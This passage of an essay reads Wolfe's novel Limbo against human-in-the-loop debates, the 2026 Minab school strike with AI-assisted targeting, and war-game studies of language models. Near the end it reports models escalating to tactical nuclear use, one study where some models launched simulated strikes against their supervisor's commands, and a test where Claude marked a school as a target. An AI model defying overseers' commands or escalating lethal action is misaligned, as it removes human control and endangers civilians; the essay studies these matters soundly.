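Drawings interrupt the novel, and in places scrawled lines run down the page where the words stop. Hayles compares the main narrative to the trunk of a body and these additions to artificial limbs. She writes "pros/e" with a slash to combine prose with "pros", the novel's slang for the limbs. She claims that the book is a cyborg too, with words and pictures forming a circuit that no single voice controls.

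Wolfe's career gives the idea some unexpected support. He had ghostwritten for the newspaper columnist Billy Rose. Raymond Rosenthal wrote *Plastics, What Everyone Should Know* (1945), which was published under Wolfe's name and covered the material from which Wolfe later made Immob's limbs.

Hayles examines in detail a drawing of a naked woman in glasses holding a huge hypodermic needle, with three artificial legs growing from each nipple. Beside her, a man without arms or legs sits in a diaper on a small platform, his mouth open as if screaming. The narrative never refers to the drawing, but the text just before it mentions Rosemary, a nurse, so Hayles identifies the woman as her.

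Hayles argues that the picture contradicts the story around it. Women under Immob are not allowed artificial limbs, yet this woman has six, more than any man can wear. Rosemary, whose suicide removed her from the plot, comes back and demands attention. Hayles also cites the woman's position on the left, where a reader sees her first, but this is weak evidence because one of the figures had to be there. The picture is also compatible with the narrator's hostility, since it shows the woman as a monster and the man as a victim. Hayles acknowledges this and argues that the picture has both effects.

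She concludes from such details that *Limbo* "knows more than it can say", meaning that the novel contains insights that Wolfe did not fully understand and that undermine his own opinions. She even attributes these insights less to Wolfe than to the "cybernetic circuit" he had imagined. A letter or draft in which Wolfe explained the drawings could refute this, but Hayles cites none. Without one, the best test is whether the book shows signs of planning at the points where she thinks he didn't fully understand his material.

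It shows several. The drawing includes Immob's artificial legs, so it was made for this novel, and Wolfe presumably drew, commissioned or at least approved it. Satirists commonly use pictures to contradict a narrator's words. The Science Fiction Studies abstract of Seed's article treats the puns as deliberate too, a way to alert readers to duplicity in politics and in human motives generally. Martine speaks of a "screen of words" that hides something from him. Wolfe had been through psychoanalysis the year before he published "Self Portrait", and he surely gave his hero that phrase deliberately.

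The strongest evidence concerns the hyphen. Bukatman quotes a passage in which an Immob lecturer celebrates "the discovery of the Hyphen between machine and man" and promises that it will let man triumph over the machine. Wolfe gave his hero's favourite idea to the movement he was ridiculing, and then had the athletes' arms open fire. He seems to have understood that a man who joins himself to a machine may not remain in charge. There is also a tension in Hayles's own argument. She says that Wolfe insisted on the hyphen in preference to the splice, which suggests a choice, but also that he could not fully articulate the alternative.

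Her claim therefore looks doubtful about machines but more convincing about women. Wolfe repeated Bergler's doctrine in earnest, so if the drawing of Rosemary undermines it, it probably does so against his wishes. The same is true of the contrast between the two rapes, which is a stronger condemnation of Martine than anything Wolfe says about him.

Piero Scaruffi objects more broadly that Hayles generalises about society from science fiction. But she also cites an estimate that about 10 percent of Americans in the 1990s were already cyborgs in the technical sense, with pacemakers, artificial joints or similar devices. And she draws on Douglas Noble, who argued that the American military had used cybernetics to transform education and industry, and described pilots and gunners as cyborgs without mentioning Wolfe.

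This evidence shows that the technology spread, but not that *Limbo* helped spread the ideas behind it. Hayles calls the novel "more than a conduit" for cybernetic ideas entering American culture in the 1950s, which assumes it was at least a conduit. Yet it had no American paperback edition until 1963, and the science-fiction magazines most likely to interest readers in those ideas gave it poor reviews. Scaruffi's objection is weaker against Hayles's reading of Wolfe himself, because Wolfe names Wiener's *Cybernetics* in his afterword and she can compare the two books directly.

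## How the warnings about machines have aged, 2000 to 2026

Ryder points out in "EMSIAC Wars" that earlier scholars had written mostly about the amputations and artificial limbs. He turned instead to the two war computers and asked who was responsible for the war they ran. He was thinking of armed drones, which the United States had by then used for years to kill terror suspects in distant countries. Armed forces often defend such weapons by promising to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve or supervise what an automated weapon does. Ryder used *Limbo* to argue that this promise is worth much less than it seems.

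### The scapegoat and the alibi

Ryder begins with obedience in *Limbo*, where the soldiers of World War III choose to follow whatever comes off the ticker tape and Martine patches up the wounded just as mechanically. He traces this behaviour to the factory, where managers broke skilled work into fixed routines and had inspectors enforce them. Computers then extended the same treatment to thought. He believes GPS tracking and "kill cams" now make soldiers more robotic in much the same way.

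Ryder draws on the French theorist René Girard to explain why people who have obeyed like machines then blame the machine. In *Violence and the Sacred* (1972), Girard argued that societies use ritual sacrifice to redirect onto a substitute the violence their members would otherwise inflict on one another. The victim's guilt or innocence doesn't matter, but the ritual works only if the participants don't fully understand what they are doing. For Ryder, EMSIAC is the substitute. People have to see it as human enough to be guilty and alien enough to condemn, and only Martine realises that it is no guiltier than everyone else.

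Girard's theory explains why the computers are blamed in *Limbo* better than it explains the violence. In his theory, a successful sacrifice should spare the community, but Immob's followers condemn the computers and then cut off their own arms and legs.

Ryder then argues that drone warfare reverses the roles in the novel, where machines take the blame for people. Computers do most of the work, including flying the aircraft, selecting targets and guiding missiles, while a human operator oversees them and takes responsibility. That operator works within a military system that has its own expectations. Ryder cites Laurie Calhoun, who argued that the agencies behind drone operations become dispensable if their operators aren't killing anyone. Operators therefore have many reasons to go along with the machine and few to refuse. The operator becomes an alibi for the machine, which is believable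 because a human might always refuse, however improbably.

A human in the loop is therefore no safeguard if the armed forces have trained that human to comply. On Ryder's account, the operator's ability to intervene matters less than having somebody to blame when something goes wrong.

### Soldiers who refuse

Soldiers, however, can refuse, as Martine does. Ryder considers two writers on this objection. Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former American lieutenant colonel, regards soldiers as autonomous weapon systems of a kind because they have always had to use their own judgement, and he notes that no commander can be completely sure they will comply. The drone theorist Grégoire Chamayou discusses a soldier who has an exposed enemy, perhaps one smoking a cigarette, in his sights and chooses not to shoot. According to Chamayou, the soldier asks himself what shooting would make him, and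 he wants to remain a combatant rather than become an assassin.

Ryder at first accepts the point and suggests that Martine, the man who baulks, may be the only properly human character. He then withdraws most of this. The enemy who gets away may kill someone later, and a robot free of fear and fatigue might have chosen better. Martine also escapes one mechanical system but then serves another when he takes over the lobotomies. Ryder concludes that a soldier baulks when his training fails, and that there may be no such thing as a "human" decision.

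Ryder's argument goes too far. If obedience proves that soldiers are programmed and refusal proves only that the programming failed, no behaviour could count against the theory. A refusal also has consequences whatever its cause, as Martine's desertion does. An operator who rejects one strike in a hundred is a poor safeguard, but better than none. The argument is more useful as a reason to ask how much time and information a particular army's operators get, and what happens to them if they say no.

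Ryder's main real-life example is Alexander Blackman, or "Marine A", a British Royal Marine who shot a wounded Taliban fighter in Afghanistan in 2011. Prosecutors tried him for murder two years later, using footage from a fellow marine's helmet camera. The court found him guilty, but a later ruling reduced the conviction to manslaughter on grounds of diminished responsibility, and he left prison after three and a half years. Ryder thinks the case exposes a contradiction between armies' desire for soldiers who obey like robots and the law's expectation, since the Nuremberg trials, that soldiers disobey criminal orders.

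The contradiction is real, but Blackman is a poor example of it. Ryder says the military would have preferred Blackman to act in a strictly robotic fashion, so the court punished him for departing from his training rather than following it. Ryder also cites a US Army survey in which 45 percent of soldiers said they would not report a comrade they saw injuring or killing a civilian. The survey is better evidence for Ryder's argument because it concerns people who are watching and could object, as a human in the loop is supposed to do.

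### The trouble with the chess game

Ryder also criticises the plot, objecting that war is not like chess because no two sides ever have equal forces on an even battlefield. When one EMSIAC breaks down, its side loses the computer it relied on for every order, so the surviving EMSIAC should win. He also wonders why the system did not collapse sooner if a single desertion could start its downfall, and why neither computer foresaw the danger or protected itself.

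He suggests that these flaws may be deliberate. The joke, as he sees it, is that people build fallible machines and then blame them for failings copied from their makers. To him, the two computers almost seem to want to die, like the masochists who designed them.

Wolfe's explanation for the shutdown is better than Ryder allows. Ryder assumes that each EMSIAC is trying to win, but Wolfe's machines only work out replies to an opponent. Designers can easily build a system that performs a narrow task well but contains no representation of the task's purpose. It is harder to believe that the officers on the surviving side would let the war stop when they could take over and win it. Still, their failure to act suits a novel about men who have lost the habit of making decisions.

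### The Minab school strike

Ryder did not compare *Limbo* to the United States' war with Iran, in which AI helped select targets, because he published his article six years before it. The war began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, software made by the American company Palantir. One strike on the first day hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the dead at 156, including 120 children, while *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives a total of more than 170.

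Maven combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program, where officers plan strikes by clicking and dragging. It can suggest and rank targets and recommend munitions, and it cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes Claude, Anthropic's language model, as a component that scans and summarises documents. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a larger role for Claude, reporting that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

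On either account, Maven makes recommendations, whereas EMSIAC gave orders, so command by machine has not arrived in the form Wolfe imagined. But the pace of the war makes the difference smaller than it sounds. A thousand targets in a day is one about every 86 seconds. That figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on each, because analysts had prepared many of the targets in advance and could review them in parallel. Still, Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to check that a target is legitimate. In a BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished, the scholar Elke Schwarz warned that people who hand much of their critical thinking to software come to depend on it.

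The arguments over blame are closer to the novel. Albergotti reports that critics were eager to blame AI in the days after the strike, but his sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blamed the human analysts who had built the target lists. The school stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound that had probably been on an American list for years. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and even Iranian business listings mentioned the school. Staff review targets in the last day or two before a strike, but reviewers working from old information would have had little reason to doubt this one.

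According to a Los Angeles Times report cited by The Decoder, investigators later found that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that the note went unseen and the military's systems didn't share information. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) adds reliance on AI-assisted targeting to the causes that Pentagon investigators identified. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so all these accounts rest on press reports.

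Ryder's scapegoat argument only partly fits this history. In *Limbo*, the people who fought the war blame the computers for it. In the Minab case, critics were the first to blame the software, and the former officials who spoke to Albergotti blamed human beings. Earlier cases show that armed forces can make this kind of mistake without a new machine. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and one that killed ten civilians in 2021. O'Connor goes back to 1988, when the crew of the warship USS *Vincennes*, with essentially no AI, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

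The reverse argument, in which the human serves as an alibi, fits better. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike. It also reports his statement that the use had not broken the company's policies, because a human makes the final decision. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) quotes him as saying that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines". Amodei could thus settle the policy question without knowing what the software had done, purely because a person came after it in the process, which is very close to what Ryder described. The rule is not a sham, though, since a well-informed person with enough time might have stopped the strike.

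Minab also counts against part of Ryder's theory. He expected the human in the loop to fail because soldiers are trained to comply. But Albergotti's military experts said the site would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school. If they are right, the reviewers failed through ignorance, not obedience. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this kind of error. He thinks whether anyone checks the results afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides.

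Checking is difficult if nobody records what the machine contributed. Wolfe's soldiers received their orders on ticker tape, which left a written record. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a US military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular airstrikes.

It is also unclear whether better software would have saved the school. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than human analysts. But International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) reports that in a newer test by the evaluation company Vals AI, Claude Opus 5.5 marked an Iranian primary school as a military target in 69 to 72 percent of simulated trials. Older Pentagon figures, which Military Times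 cites from a 2024 report, put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60 percent, against 84 percent for human analysts. A simulation and a two-year-old average cannot show what would have happened at Minab, but they are good reasons not to assume that AI would have avoided the error.

### From games to strategy

In the novel, specialists turn a computer into a chess champion and then into a general. A real computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, about four decades later than in "Self Portrait", but chess programs did not go on to run wars. Maven instead began in 2017 as a project to identify objects in drone footage, and language models such as Claude came later. Researchers have since begun to test how language models behave in war games.

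Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, act as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time without seeing the other's choice, as can happen in war, and Payne compares this to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma "rather than Chess". To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and told only that model.

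Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 86 percent of its games. Gemini did so in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident made an already extreme choice worse. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, from minor ones to surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when losing.

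Deadlines made a large difference. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game and used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17 percent of them. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won three-quarters. Each deadline came with its own scenario, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. Even so, an army that tested a model only in a setting where it was cautious might wrongly conclude that it would be cautious in others.

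These results do not show that a language model would start a nuclear war if a government gave it the power to. The models played a game with invented countries and no real victims, and newer models have replaced them. The games also had no human players for comparison, though Payne cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran every game in English, and investigates whether prompts in other languages can make models more restrained.

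Wolfe worried about machines that worked exactly as designed and people who obeyed their every order. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a different danger. In tests on 12 language models, some launched simulated nuclear strikes in violation of their supervisor's commands, and models with stronger reasoning were no safer. EMSIAC never disobeys in this way, and it fails only when the war moves outside the conditions it was built for.

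The Iran war parallels that failure. Feldstein told O'Connor that targeting systems produce as many valuable targets as possible but do not determine whether hitting them will win the war, and that leaders had confused the two. American forces had struck 13,000 targets within a month. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, had reportedly warned Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Unlike the war in *Limbo*, this one went on, and Iranian forces were still attacking American bases and oil tankers in November.
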